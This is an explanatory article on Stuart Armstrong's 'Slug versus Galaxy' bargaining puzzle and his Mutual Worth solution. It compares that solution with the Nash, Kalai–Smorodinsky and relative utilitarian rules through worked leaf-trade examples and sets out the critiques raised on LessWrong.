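# Slug versus Galaxy: Stuart Armstrong's puzzle about bargaining between vastly unequal agents

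## Rules for dividing gains before 2013

"Slug versus Galaxy" is a thought experiment in bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties should share the benefits of an agreement. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, posed it in *Gains from trade* (Armstrong, 2013), a post on the forum LessWrong. In the post, a slug that may own one leaf meets the New Republic, which owns a galaxy, including its factories and battle fleets. Both have preferences, and each holds something the other could use. The puzzle is how they should divide the gains from dealing with each other.

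Economists already had two standard rules for dividing gains, one from 1950 and one from 1975. A more ambitious idea was to put both parties' preferences on a common scale, add them up and have everyone work to maximize the total. Armstrong was unhappy with all three. His reasons are easiest to follow with numerical examples, which require a little theory first. From here on, the two parties are called the Slug and the Galaxy.

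### Utility, defaults and possible deals

A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The agent's preferences among gambles determine how far apart the numbers are. If the Slug is indifferent between four leaves for certain and a coin toss for eight leaves or none, then the number for four leaves must be halfway between the numbers for eight and for none. Enough comparisons of this kind determine the whole function except for its zero and its unit, which are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. The mathematician John Nash wrote in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) that if u is a correct utility function for someone, so is au + b, for any positive a and any b.

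Doubling all the Slug's utilities changes none of its choices, but it doubles the Slug's influence on any sum of its utility and the Galaxy's. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, notes that nothing in the theory of gambles supports the claim that one person is happier than another, and that a bargainer could sway a raw sum by declaring bigger numbers. Anyone who wants to add utilities therefore has to normalise them first, by choosing a zero and a unit for each agent. Different normalisations give the parties different weights, and the preferences alone do not determine which one is right.

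Kıbrıs (2008) sets out two further ingredients of a bargaining problem in the textbook chapter *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. The first is the set of possible outcomes, each recorded as a pair of utilities. Lotteries count as outcomes too, so the set has no gaps or dents, because a gamble on any two deals gives a point between them. The second is the default point, or disagreement point, which is what each side gets if there is no deal. Either side can bring about the default by walking away, but every other outcome requires both sides to consent.

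Armstrong's way of getting a clear default is to put the Slug and the Galaxy at opposite ends of a regulated wormhole, through which only safe and simple goods can pass. If the talks fail, each goes home with what it brought. (Where one side can set the default by force, matters get harder.)

A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither side worse off. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no Pareto improvement on it is possible. There are usually a great many such outcomes, so two parties who agree to choose a Pareto optimal outcome can still disagree about which one.

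### The leaf trade

Suppose the Slug's one leaf is worth 100 units of resources to the Galaxy. The Galaxy owns 1,000,000 units and can turn each into a leaf for the Slug. Both value their goods linearly, so the thousandth leaf pleases the Slug as much as the first.

If the Slug hands over its leaf and the Galaxy pays t leaves for it, the Slug's position changes by t − 1 and the Galaxy's by 100 − t. Both gain at any price between 1 and 100. The two changes add up to 99 because each unit the Galaxy gives up becomes one leaf for the Slug, so the price only determines how they divide the 99.

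### Nash's solution: the largest product

Nash did not begin with a formula. He asked which conditions any reasonable rule should meet, and then showed that only one rule meets them all. In the now usual wording there are four:

- Pareto optimality: the rule never picks an outcome that leaves a Pareto improvement unused.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both sides get the same.
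- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of someone's utility function does not change the actual deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some of the outcomes that the parties did not choose drop out, their choice stays where it was.

The only rule that meets these conditions picks the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the default. To prove this, take that outcome and rescale both utilities so that each side gains exactly 1. No possible outcome can now have gains that add up to more than 2, because some gamble between it and (1, 1) would then have a larger product. The whole set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line where gains add up to 2. On that larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality require the rule to pick (1, 1). Returning to the original set removes only outcomes the rule didn't pick, so by the fourth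 condition it still picks (1, 1).

In the leaf trade, the product of the two gains is (t − 1)(100 − t), which peaks at t = 50.5, where each side gains 49.5. In Nash's own paper, two people who can pay each other in money, and who value it about linearly, likewise end up with equal money profits. Leaves serve as the money in the leaf trade. Without such a currency, the gains need not look equal. In Nash's example of two boys who swap toys and pocket knives, Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but the scales are arbitrary, so it is meaningless to ask who did better.

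Armstrong's objection that a product of utilities "makes no intrinsic sense at all" seems a little harsh, because using the product keeps arbitrary units from affecting which deal is chosen. If the Slug's utility is multiplied by ten, every product grows tenfold, so the same deal still has the largest product. A model of haggling that Kıbrıs recounts also supports the rule. In it, two parties who dislike delay take turns making offers, and the result approaches Nash's solution as they become more patient.

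The more serious problem for this puzzle is that the price doesn't depend on the Galaxy's size. It would be 50.5 leaves whether the Galaxy owned 100 units or a trillion. Economists have a version of the rule that accounts for bargaining power. It raises each side's gain to an exponent representing that power, with the exponents adding up to 1, and keeps all of Nash's conditions except symmetry. If the Galaxy's exponent is 0.99, the price falls to 1.99 leaves. But someone has to choose the 0.99, because it can't be derived from the preferences or the list of possible deals.

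### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution: equal fractions of the ideal

Independence of irrelevant alternatives was the most criticized condition. If a law caps the price of a leaf at 60, Nash's solution stays at 50.5, because that price is still allowed. Yet the cap rules out all the deals the Slug would have liked best and none of the Galaxy's favourites, and one might expect that to affect the price.

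The game theorists Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept Nash's first three conditions and replaced the fourth with monotonicity, which says that if the set of possible deals grows and one side's best possible result stays the same, the other side should not end up with less. Nash's rule breaks this condition. For example, the best compromise might at first give each side 75% of its ideal gain. Better deals then become available, including one that gives the first side 100% and the second side 70%. With suitable numbers, the product is larger there, so Nash's rule moves to that deal. The second side then loses from the expansion, although the first side's ideal gain did not rise.

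Their four conditions also allow only one rule. Each side's ideal point is the best result it could get. The rule gives both sides the same fraction of their ideal gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the leaf trade, the Slug's ideal price is 100 and the Galaxy's is 1. Each side would gain 99 at its ideal price, so the rule gives each half of that, and the price is again 50.5. Under the price cap of 60, however, the Slug's ideal gain falls to 59 and the rule lowers the price to about 38.

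The two rules agree in the uncapped case because the deals from which both sides gain form a triangle. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, notes that on a triangle every rule with the three shared conditions gives each side at least the midpoint. The rules give different prices once the edge of the triangle bends. If the Slug's utility is the square root of its number of leaves, so that extra leaves matter less and less, and the Galaxy's utility is unchanged, Nash's price drops to about 37.4 leaves and the Kalai–Smorodinsky price to about 40.8. In general, both rules give a worse deal to the side that is more averse to risk, which is bad for the poor if they are the ones who cannot afford to gamble.

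The price depends heavily on how the ideal point is defined. The figure of 50.5 uses the textbook definition in Kıbrıs, which counts only deals that leave nobody below the default. Kıbrıs also mentions a 1978 variant by Kalai and Rosenthal that takes the best result over all possible outcomes, including those that leave someone below the default. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023), a technical report on bargaining between distant agents, defines the ideal point in the same wide way. Under this definition, the Slug's ideal is to keep its leaf and receive the Galaxy's entire stock, a gain of 1,000,000, while the Galaxy's ideal is to take the leaf for nothing, a gain of 100. Giving each the same fraction of its ideal gain puts the price at about 99.99 leaves. Nearly all of the gain goes to the Slug because its ideal gain is so much larger.

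### Adding utilities on a common scale

About a year before the post, people at the Future of Humanity Institute had tried to find a single way to settle negotiations, and perhaps also to merge competing moral theories. By Armstrong's account, they learned a lot about how hard this was and solved very little. They did come to think that the solution should be a weighted sum, in which each utility function gets a weight and everyone maximises the total.

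Treutlein reviews a theorem that supports that form and goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. If a compromise utility function ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every individual does, it must be a weighted sum of the individual utility functions. Treutlein also shows that parties acting separately generally have to use the same weights to capture all the gains from trade. Neither result determines what the weights should be.

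The Oxford group found problems with every choice. Min–max normalisation had the most good properties, though Armstrong calls it "a very silly one". It scales each utility function so that its worst attainable outcome is 0 and its best is 1.

Economists have taken it seriously. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, start from the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed for combining many people's rankings into one and proved impossible to meet together. They weaken these conditions, apply them to preferences over lotteries, and show that only one method meets them: scale everyone's utility between 0 and 1 and add. They accept that supposedly irrelevant alternatives can then affect the result. They argue that measuring how strongly someone prefers one thing to another requires comparing both with other things.

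Pivato adapted the method to bargaining by putting 0 at the status quo and 1 at the best deal that leaves nobody below it. This version protects both sides, but in the leaf trade it names no price. Every price from 1 to 100 gives the same total, exactly 1. (Pivato's theorems set such straight-line cases aside.)

Plain min–max normalisation does give an answer, but it leaves the Galaxy with only the Slug's original leaf. The Slug's outcomes run from 0 leaves to 1,000,001, its own leaf plus one for every unit the Galaxy has, so each leaf counts for 1/1,000,001 in the sum. The Galaxy's outcomes run from 0 to 1,000,100, so each of its units counts for 1/1,000,100. Turning a unit into a leaf for the Slug therefore adds slightly more to the total than it takes away, and this holds for all 1,000,000 units. The original leaf goes to the Galaxy because it counts for about a hundred times as much there.

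This all-or-nothing result comes from the linear utilities and depends on a difference of about one part in ten thousand between the weights. The result is less extreme if each side's utility is the square root of what it holds. The largest total then comes from giving the Slug about 500,075 units, roughly half of the galaxy's wealth, in exchange for a leaf.

The Galaxy has little reason to accept min–max normalisation. It keeps 1,000,000 units if it refuses a deal, but the rule leaves it with the equivalent of 100, or about 500,000 in the milder case. One could defend the rule as fair because the Slug's preferences deserve as much weight as anyone's. Armstrong replies that the republic is itself a merger of countless individual preferences, so equal weights treat one slug as the equal of all its citizens together. This reply has force, but it depends on the number of citizens. It would not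 apply to a lone tyrant with the same fleets and factories, who would have just as little reason to accept the rule.

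## Armstrong's 2013 proposal: the Mutual Worth solution

The Galaxy would accept a rule only if it reflected the difference in power between the two sides, and by Armstrong's account the Oxford project never came close to finding such a rule. "Power" is vague, and two parties may disagree about how much of it each has. But an agent can use power only by making decisions, and it would have none if it couldn't change any of them. In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong therefore looks for a way to measure what each side's decisions are worth to the other.

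Armstrong describes trade as an exchange of influence over decisions. When the Galaxy offers the Slug leaves, it is really offering to act partly on the Slug's preferences, as though it had copied the Slug's utility function into its own. The Slug offers the same in return, though it has far fewer decisions to offer. Armstrong thinks two agents who expect to meet again should merge their utility functions completely, especially if they don't know how often they will meet or what they will bargain over. To do this, they put the two functions on a common scale, add them, and from then on both maximise the sum.

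### The case for adding

Armstrong had earlier argued for adding the players' utilities, using an example about an aircraft carrier. Two players can take €1 and €3, €2 each, or €3 and €1, and they get nothing if they disagree. A fourth option gives one particular player an aircraft carrier and the other nothing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution amounts to a gamble, at about even odds, between giving that player the carrier and giving the other player €3.

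Suppose the players must choose their rule before a fair coin decides which of them will have the option of getting a carrier. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, each can expect a one-in-four chance of a carrier, plus about a euro. If they agree instead that whoever has the option takes it, each has a one-in-two chance. Players who value carriers much more than euros will prefer the second rule, so insisting on equal fractions in each game makes both of them worse off.

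In general, the players should fix an exchange rate between their utilities once, then maximise the weighted sum in every game. No other plan can be better for both of them in expectation. A plan that was better for both would have a higher expected weighted sum, but that sum is an average over the possible games, and their plan already maximises the sum in each one. Conversely, any plan that they can't improve on for both must maximise a weighted sum of this kind. *A fungibility theorem*, a later LessWrong post, restates the result as advice to a single agent with several values.

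The proof works only if the games are independent. It fails if the first prize is a left shoe and the second a right shoe, because winning one changes what the other is worth. The proof also works for any exchange rate. Each side would prefer a rate that favours itself, so the players would have to bargain over the rate, which brings back the original problem. Armstrong's 2013 proposal is a way to set the rate.

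### The rule

The default gives each utility function a natural zero. For the other fixed point, Armstrong asks how well a side would do if it controlled all of the other side's decisions, and gives that outcome the value 1. If u is a side's utility from a deal, d its utility at the default and U its utility with full control of the other side, then the rule picks the outcome with the largest total, over both sides, of

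(u − d) / (U − d)

Each fraction is the share of a side's ideal gain that the side actually gets. A change in the zero or the unit of either utility function cancels out. Armstrong called this the Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution because it depends on what each side's decisions are worth to the other.

In the leaf trade, full control would gain the Slug 1,000,000 leaves and the Galaxy 100 units. At a price of t leaves the total is

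(t − 1) / 1,000,000 + (100 − t) / 100

Each additional leaf the Galaxy gives the Slug adds a millionth to the first fraction and subtracts a hundredth from the second. The total is therefore largest at t = 0, where the Galaxy takes the Slug's leaf and gives nothing in return. The Galaxy then scores 1 and the Slug loses a millionth of a point.

This result doesn't depend much on the utilities being linear. If the Slug's utility is the square root of its number of leaves, the price rises only to about 0.0025 of a leaf.

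The Galaxy's weight comes partly from how little it values the leaf. If the leaf is worth v units to the Galaxy, each of its units counts for 1/v in the sum, so its weight per unit grows without limit as v approaches zero. One unit for the Galaxy counts as much as 10,000 leaves for the Slug when v is 100, and as much as 100 million when v is 0.01. Transferring the leaf always adds one point to the sum for the Galaxy and subtracts a millionth for the Slug, so the Galaxy gets the leaf however small v is. This holds even when v is below 1 and no price could leave both sides better off.

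Armstrong denied that the stronger party must always come out ahead, and told a sceptical commenter that the Slug could easily have preferences that would win it two leaves. Under this rule, a Slug with modest wishes does better than one that would like the whole galaxy. If the Slug wants two leaves and has no use for a third, its ideal gain is a single leaf, which counts for a full point. The Galaxy loses only a fiftieth of a point by paying two units, so the price is 2.

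Armstrong meant the two sides to set the scale once, for all their future dealings. The aircraft carrier example shows why. If the players set the scale after the coin toss, the carrier is worth one point to the player who can have it, and €3 is worth one point to the other. Taking the carrier scores exactly 1. Giving €1 to the first player and €3 to the second scores slightly more, because the €1 adds a tiny fraction of a point to the second player's full point. They would therefore choose the euros over the carrier. If they set the scale before the toss, their prospects are the same, so their weights are equal, and whoever has the option takes the carrier.

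### Adding and equalising

Armstrong uses the same ideal points for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but there they give nearly the opposite result. The price is again about 99.99 leaves, and each side gets about one ten-thousandth of its ideal gain.

Dividing by a large ideal gain has opposite effects under the two rules. If the rule adds the fractions, each of the Slug's leaves counts for very little, but if it equalises them, the Slug needs a great many leaves to reach even a small fraction. Full control of the other side therefore works as a measure of power only when the fractions are added, because the ideal points do not favour the stronger side by themselves.

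Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, looks for rules that give the same answer whether the parties think in terms of gains over no agreement or sacrifices from their ideals. When no option leaves anyone below the default, and each side's gains are scaled from 0 at the default to 1 at its largest gain, any such rule must pick a point between the largest sum of gains and the largest equal gain. With Armstrong's ideal points, the ends of this range would be prices of 0 and 99.99, so it would rule out hardly anything in the leaf trade.

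### Does the Nash solution ignore power?

Armstrong objects that Nash's solution "has no concept of relative power", and adds that the result would be the same even if one player had no decisions to make. The first claim is right as long as the default stays the same, since Nash's price would still be 50.5 if the Galaxy were a thousand times larger.

However, the leaf trade doesn't illustrate the alternative's advantage very well, because the Mutual Worth price doesn't change either. It is 0 for any Galaxy with more than 100 units. The price does depend on the Galaxy's size if the Slug has square-root utility. The thousandfold increase then cuts the Mutual Worth price from about 0.0025 of a leaf to about 0.0000025, while Nash's price stays at 37.4.

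Power can still affect Nash's solution by changing the default. Suppose the Galaxy could grow a substitute leaf for 20 units if the talks failed. It would then pay the Slug at most 20, and the Nash price would fall to 10.5. Force can also change the default. The remark about a player with no decisions is harder to accept, because refusing a deal is a decision. If the Slug couldn't refuse, the Galaxy could take the leaf without asking, and neither rule could start from a default in which the Slug still had the leaf.

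### How much a side can lose

If x and y are the two sides' fractions, every Mutual Worth outcome satisfies x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 and x + y ≥ 0. The first two conditions hold because neither side can do better than its ideal. The third holds because the rule picks the outcome with the largest total, and the default, which is always available, has a total of 0. On a graph, the conditions form a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

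Part of the triangle lies below zero for one side or the other, so a side can end up worse off than if it had not taken part, which never happens under the older rules. Armstrong's example is the outcome (1/2, −1/4), which the rule would pick if no other outcome had a total above 1/4. But no side can fall below −1, so it can lose at most as much utility as it would have gained from full control of the other. For the Galaxy, that is the value of one leaf, and Armstrong expects this limit to make powerful parties willing to take part. The limit does little to protect the Slug, which could in theory lose as much utility as a million extra leaves would bring.

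Armstrong thought losses would be rare. If a few possible outcomes lie at random points in the triangle, the one with the highest total will very probably benefit both sides. If any outcome has a total above 1, neither side can lose, because neither can contribute more than 1 to the winning total. But the outcomes of real trades aren't scattered at random. In the leaf trade, the possible prices lie along a straight line, the best total is 0.999999, and the Slug loses its leaf.

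Armstrong notes that one could also restrict the rule to Pareto improvements. The Slug would then receive 1 for its leaf, exactly what the leaf was worth to it, and the Galaxy would keep the entire gain of 99. Armstrong prefers the unrestricted rule because of what each side can expect over many encounters.

### The average-gain argument

An agent that knew which deals were on offer would favour whichever rule gave it the most. Armstrong instead imagines an agent that doesn't know whom it will meet, what the others will want, or which of its own wishes they could satisfy. As a first approximation, it might assume it is as likely to face any situation as the same situation with the two roles swapped.

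If the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both sides a fraction h, the agent gets h in either role. Under Mutual Worth it gets x in one role and y in the other, for an average of (x + y)/2. Since (h, h) is a possible outcome and Mutual Worth picks the outcome with the largest total, x + y ≥ 2h, so the average is at least h. In the leaf trade, the average is about 0.5 under Mutual Worth and about 0.0001 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

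Armstrong uses the same reasoning to defend deals in which one agent loses. An agent that accepts (1/2, −1/4) and its mirror image gains 1/2 in one case and loses 1/4 in the other, for an average of 1/8. If it accepted only Pareto improvements and these were the only deals available, it would get 0 both times. Critics soon attacked the argument for averaging fractions that come from different scales.

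Pivato had already proved a more careful version for a related rule. Pivato's agent expects an endless series of random bargaining problems and is equally likely to have any role in each, such as landlord or tenant, employer or employee. Its utilities are not comparable across roles. If they were, the best rule in expectation would be to maximise their sum. Pivato therefore considers only rules that don't depend on the choice of zero and unit for each utility. The best of these is to scale each side's utility from 0 at the status quo to 1 at its best acceptable deal, and maximise the total.

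The theorem assumes that the scales are independent of the shape of the problem and, on average, equally large for every role. Pivato calls such assumptions "fairly restrictive". Without them, the best rule is generally a weighted sum, with weights that depend on which problems the agent expects to face. In practice, once people learn which problem they face, they can probably find another rule that would give them more. Everyone would therefore need to commit irrevocably in advance, with a heavy penalty for breaking the commitment.

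### Relative utilitarianism

Pivato's relative utilitarian bargaining solution, published in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2009, is the closest thing in economics to Armstrong's proposal. Both rules add fractions of an ideal gain. Pivato's ideal, called a "dictatorship utility", is the most an agent could get without pushing anyone below the status quo, a limit that Armstrong's ideal doesn't have.

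The price in the leaf trade depends on this choice as much as on whether one adds or equalises:

| | Ideal point limited to deals that leave nobody below the default | Ideal point with full control of the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Equalise the fractions | 50.5 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | about 99.99 |
| Add the fractions | any price from 1 to 100 (relative utilitarian) | 0 (Mutual Worth) |

Armstrong's post offers no set of conditions from which the rule follows, as Nash's solution follows from four. Relative utilitarianism has several. Pivato imagines an arbitrator who ranks bargaining rules and whose ranking meets three conditions:

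- Global Pareto: a rule that is never worse for anyone, and sometimes better for someone, ranks higher.
- Strong Linearity: if one rule ranks above another, it still does so after the arbitrator mixes each of them, by the same lottery, with some third rule. The odds of the lottery may vary from problem to problem.
- Dictatorship Indifference: a rule that always gives the whole gain to one side ranks the same whichever side it favours.

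If the arbitrator's ranking meets these conditions, no rule can rank above the relative utilitarian one, and it is the only rule for which this always holds. The third condition has the most influence on the scale, because it treats one side's entire gain as equal to the other's. Pivato doubts that bargainers would accept it, since people tend to find their own dictatorship less objectionable than anyone else's, but thinks it reasonable for a neutral arbitrator. Armstrong's rule would need a much stranger version of this condition, in which the Slug's complete control of the Galaxy counts for exactly as much as the Galaxy's complete control of the Slug. The Galaxy would have even less reason than an arbitrator to accept it.

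Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, reaches the relative utilitarian solution from a different starting point. An arbitrator has to give an indivisible object to one of two people. Under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, the arbitrator would toss a coin. But the expected utility of a toss is the average of the utilities of its two results, so an arbitrator who maximises expected utility can't strictly prefer the toss to both results. Peitler therefore requires that randomising never make the group strictly better or worse off than choosing among the best outcomes directly. Only relative utilitarianism satisfies this requirement together with more familiar conditions, including a weakened form of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

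The obvious objection is that the coin toss was fair. Peitler replies that fairness can mean equal consideration rather than equal results, and points out that American Arbitration Association arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. The reply supports Armstrong's preference for adding over equalising. It doesn't support letting a side fall below the default, which both Peitler's rule and Pivato's forbid.

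Peitler also gives conditions for a weighted version that can represent differences in bargaining power. Someone has to supply the weights, as with the exponents in the weighted Nash solution. Armstrong's restricted rule, which allows only Pareto improvements, amounts to this weighted version with weights calculated from the ideal gains. In the leaf trade, these weights favour the Galaxy by 10,000 to 1. Because the utilities are linear, any weights favouring the Galaxy would have given the same price of 1.

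### What the post left open

Armstrong had a baby on the way and no time to develop the idea, so he published it unpolished and listed several directions for others to pursue. One was to find conditions that only this rule satisfies. Another was to replace the default, perhaps by setting a side's zero at what it would get if an agent with exactly opposite preferences, or an agent chosen at random, controlled the other side's decisions.

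Armstrong thought the most important question was what happens when several agents meet at different times and apply the rule at each meeting, and whether the order matters. Armstrong hoped for a rule that would stay stable among large numbers of agents who don't know how many others there are or whom they will meet next, but admitted in the comments to not yet knowing how best to put more than two agents on one scale.

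The order in which agents meet can change the outcome. Suppose three agents own 4, 3 and 5 units of the same resource, and each has utility that increases linearly with the amount it gets. When two of them meet, the poorer one has more to gain from controlling the richer, so its utility gets the smaller weight and the richer one takes everything. If the agents with 4 and 3 units meet first, they form a merged agent with 7 units that serves only the one that started with 4. The merged agent then meets the agent with 5 units and, being richer, takes everything, so the agent that started with 4 ends up with all 12. If the agent with 5 units is part of the first meeting, it ends up with all 12 instead.

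## Objections and the problem of lying, 2013 to 2014

The rule soon drew criticism for giving everything to the richer side. In the comments on *Gains from trade*, LessWrong contributor Wei Dai posted two examples and wondered why so many readers had voted for the post when so few were asking whether its rule gave sensible results.

### A small lead takes everything

In one example, Alice owns slightly more of a resource than Carol, and both value it linearly. Say Alice has 101 units and Carol has 100. Alice would gain 100 units by controlling Carol, and Carol would gain 101 by controlling Alice, so each unit is worth 1/100 of a point to Alice and 1/101 to Carol. Their combined points are highest when Alice takes all 201 units. If Carol had started with 102 units, she would have taken everything. No exchange could benefit them both, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would leave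 each with what she had.

Another commenter pointed out that Alice might then have to turn down a gift. Suppose that before the two meet, someone offers Alice 10 units on condition that Carol gets 12. If Alice accepts, she will have 111 units to Carol's 112, and Carol will take everything. If she refuses, she ends up with 201. The commenter suggested setting the default before the offer, because accepting it is one of the decisions Carol would value controlling. This works in the example, since Alice's ideal gain becomes 122 and Carol's 123, so Alice can accept the gift and still take everything. But the default then no longer describes what would happen without a deal, because Alice would accept the 10 units even without one.

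Armstrong agreed with Wei Dai's calculation and said that any rule that maximises a sum behaves this way. When the possible outcomes lie on a straight line, the maximum is almost always at one end. Nash's solution is more likely to be in the middle, which many people find more acceptable, but Armstrong saw no reason to prefer the middle. Utilities already include an agent's aversion to risk, so an agent that could end up at either end should be content with the average. Real valuations are also rarely linear. People usually care less about each additional unit, which keeps the straight stretches short.

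The point about averages only holds if each agent is equally likely to get the good end or the bad end. Alice and Carol can count their units beforehand, and Carol knows which end she will get.

### Preferences can outweigh power

In Wei Dai's other example, Alice and Bob start with one unit of resources each, and Alice's utility is linear. Bob values the first unit as much as Alice would, but each further unit a ninth as much. He has no use for anything beyond 1.9 units, so his ideal gain is 0.1, and the rule multiplies his utility by 10. Between 1 and 1.9 units, Bob gains 10/9 of a point for each extra unit, while Alice loses 1 point. Bob ends up with 1.9 units and Alice with 0.1.

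Armstrong confirmed this, but attributed it to Bob's low ideal point rather than to diminishing returns as such. If Alice's utility jumped to 2 when she had 1.05 units and rose no further, she would get 1.05 and Bob 0.95. The jump gives her a full point, while Bob loses half a point by giving up 0.05 units.

Another critic applied the idea to a self-centred slug, which cares about its own leaf and hardly at all about the rest of the galaxy. Its faint interest in every further leaf leaves it worse off than a slug that wants only two leaves and gets both. Suppose that its first leaf is worth 1 to it and each of the next million is worth a billionth. Its ideal gain is then 0.001, so it would lose 1,000 points if it were left without a leaf. The rule therefore gives it one leaf in exchange for its own, and the Galaxy keeps the whole gain of 99.

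The outcome also depends on the Galaxy's preferences. One reader showed that the Slug could never get a second leaf from a Galaxy that collected leaves and cared a little less about each additional one. Gaining the Slug's leaf would be worth 1 point to such a Galaxy, so losing a leaf would lower its score by more than 1, while the Slug can gain at most 1. The leaf trade avoids this only because the Slug's leaf is worth 100 of the Galaxy's ordinary units.

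Armstrong also gave an example in which the poorer agent gets everything. Alice has $1,000, Bob has $1,100, and all they can do is give each other money. With linear utilities, Bob gets it all. Armstrong instead has Alice value having $2,100 at 1, $1,000 at 0 and nothing at −1, while Bob values $2,100 at 1, $1,100 at 0 and nothing at −0.5, with straight lines between these values. Their utilities add up to 0.5 if Alice takes all the money, and to 0 if Bob takes it or if nobody pays, so Alice gets the $2,100. The critic who had thought this impossible replied that Alice could never get everything if Bob's utility was linear. Armstrong found a utility function that would get her all but about $100.

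Armstrong called the first of these examples artificial and used it only to show that power doesn't determine the result. The example does show this, but it also weakens the claim that the rule measures power, because the shape of an agent's preferences can matter more than what the agent owns, and agents can sometimes change their preferences. The critic who described the self-centred slug noted that if everyone used this rule, agents would benefit from no longer caring about things they didn't expect to affect. Another predicted a dystopia in which agents redesigned their own preferences and hunted for partners who would have to hand over their resources. Armstrong replied to the first critic that a slug that can gain little can also lose little. This limits the damage from any one deal but doesn't remove the incentive for agents to change their preferences.

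### Is it still bargaining?

Several readers objected to deals that leave one side below the default. One doubted that "bargaining" was the right word for such deals, and another said the same of "trade". They also argued that if a straight line of possible outcomes crosses the region where both sides gain, its ends usually lie outside that region. A rule that picks an end will then make one side worse off, unless its weights are chosen to prevent this.

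Armstrong responded by offering the variant limited to Pareto improvements, which removes the worst results. Alice and Carol keep their 101 and 100 units, Alice and Bob keep one unit each, and nobody hands over $1,000. But when there are gains to share, the variant can still give them all to one side, as it does in the leaf trade with its price of 1.

Armstrong still preferred the unrestricted rule, noting that outcomes with a total above 1, which rule out losses, fill a quarter of the triangle of possible results. A critic replied that outcomes are harder to find the better they are for both sides, and that good outcomes tend to cluster, so a negotiation has either many or none. In the cases this critic tried, totals above 1 seemed unlikely unless the gains were very large compared with what the parties brought to the negotiation.

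Another critic doubted that most encounters offer large gains. The critic's example was two strangers passing in the street, who would each profit from controlling the other's wallet but have nothing useful to exchange. Armstrong replied that the scale is meant to cover all their future dealings, and that people in the same economy gain enormously from trade. This is a better defence of a permanent agreement between two parties than of a rule for single encounters. It also depends on how much the two parties will deal with each other.

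### Averaging fractions of different sizes

Armstrong accepted losses mainly because of the average-gain argument that an agent that doesn't know its future partners expects more from the largest sum than from equal fractions. But this argument averages fractions of an ideal gain that changes from one encounter to the next.

One commenter gave an example in which Alice has 100 units and is equally likely to meet Carol, who has 101, or Dave, who has 1. All three have linear utilities. Alice would lose all 100 of her units to Carol, which scores about −0.99 because she could ideally have gained 101. She would gain Dave's single unit, which scores 1. Her average score is therefore slightly positive, about 0.005, even though she loses 49.5 units on average.

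Armstrong replied that the argument assumed maximum ignorance about whom one might meet, what they could do and what they valued. An agent that knew as much as Alice could look for a better rule. Armstrong added that her preference for other rules would disappear if Dave had only slightly less than she did. With linear utilities, however, her preference would remain. She can win no more than a poorer partner owns, which is less than 100, and she loses all 100 to a richer one, so at even odds she always loses on average.

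Another commenter was reminded of the two envelopes paradox. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold half or double your amount, for an average of 1.25 times yours, so it seems you should switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back. The mistake is to treat "your amount" as a fixed unit, when it is the smaller sum in one case and the larger in the other. Averaging shares of an ideal gain can go wrong in the same way, because a share of a powerful partner's resources is worth more than the same share of a weak partner's.

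Armstrong replied that power need not determine which role an agent ends up in. An agent that can produce ten million different goods might meet someone who wants only one of them and offers only one other. How much each of them values those two goods determines the shape of the bargain, and the rest of the agent's wealth hardly matters. Any agent, powerful or weak, could therefore face a bargain and its mirror image equally often.

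The critic who had given the example of the strangers in the street replied with one about a treasure hunt. Alice and Bob can find a large treasure together. Bob could find a smaller one alone, and Alice could find nothing. If the smaller treasure is worth a third as much to Bob as the large one, his ideal gain is the remaining two thirds, so everything he receives counts 1.5 times as much as it otherwise would. Alice gets an object only if its share of the total value is at least 1.5 times as large by her valuation as by Bob's. If they agree about what the objects are worth, Bob gets them all, whereas Nash's solution would give Alice a third. Armstrong thought the rule was less harsh than this suggests, because Alice gets the things she particularly likes if Bob could find only a little alone, and she isn't contributing much if he could find a lot. The critic still expected her to get less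 than half of the extra treasure they find by working together, even by her own valuation.

This critic argued that Armstrong's conclusion requires the results to be reversed while each side's power stays the same, which the critic thought almost certainly false. It would not be enough for the same game to occur with the roles reversed. Armstrong conceded that the argument was a proof from "premises of uncertain validity" and planned to set out those premises properly later.

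The argument does work if the size of an agent's ideal gain is unrelated to the fraction it receives. Pivato's theorem for relative utilitarianism needs a similar assumption, but that assumption is harder to justify under the Mutual Worth rule, because a large ideal gain reduces an agent's weight. An agent therefore tends to receive its smallest fractions, or its losses, when it has the most at stake, so the average fraction overstates its prospects. If tastes and skills vary widely, the link might be weak and the argument roughly right, but the argument fails if everyone wants much the same resources.

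### What a liar can get

All of this assumes that the parties report their preferences honestly. Armstrong had already published a proof in pictures that, under a few other assumptions, any rule that always picks a Pareto optimal outcome rewards lying in at least one situation. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013), he asked how much a liar could gain.

An outcome is admissible under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions if it is a Pareto improvement on the default, and under Mutual Worth if its total is higher than the default's. Leaving lotteries aside, a player who knows everyone's preferences can make any of the three rules pick the admissible outcome they like best by lying. They declare utilities for the other admissible outcomes so low that none of them remains admissible.

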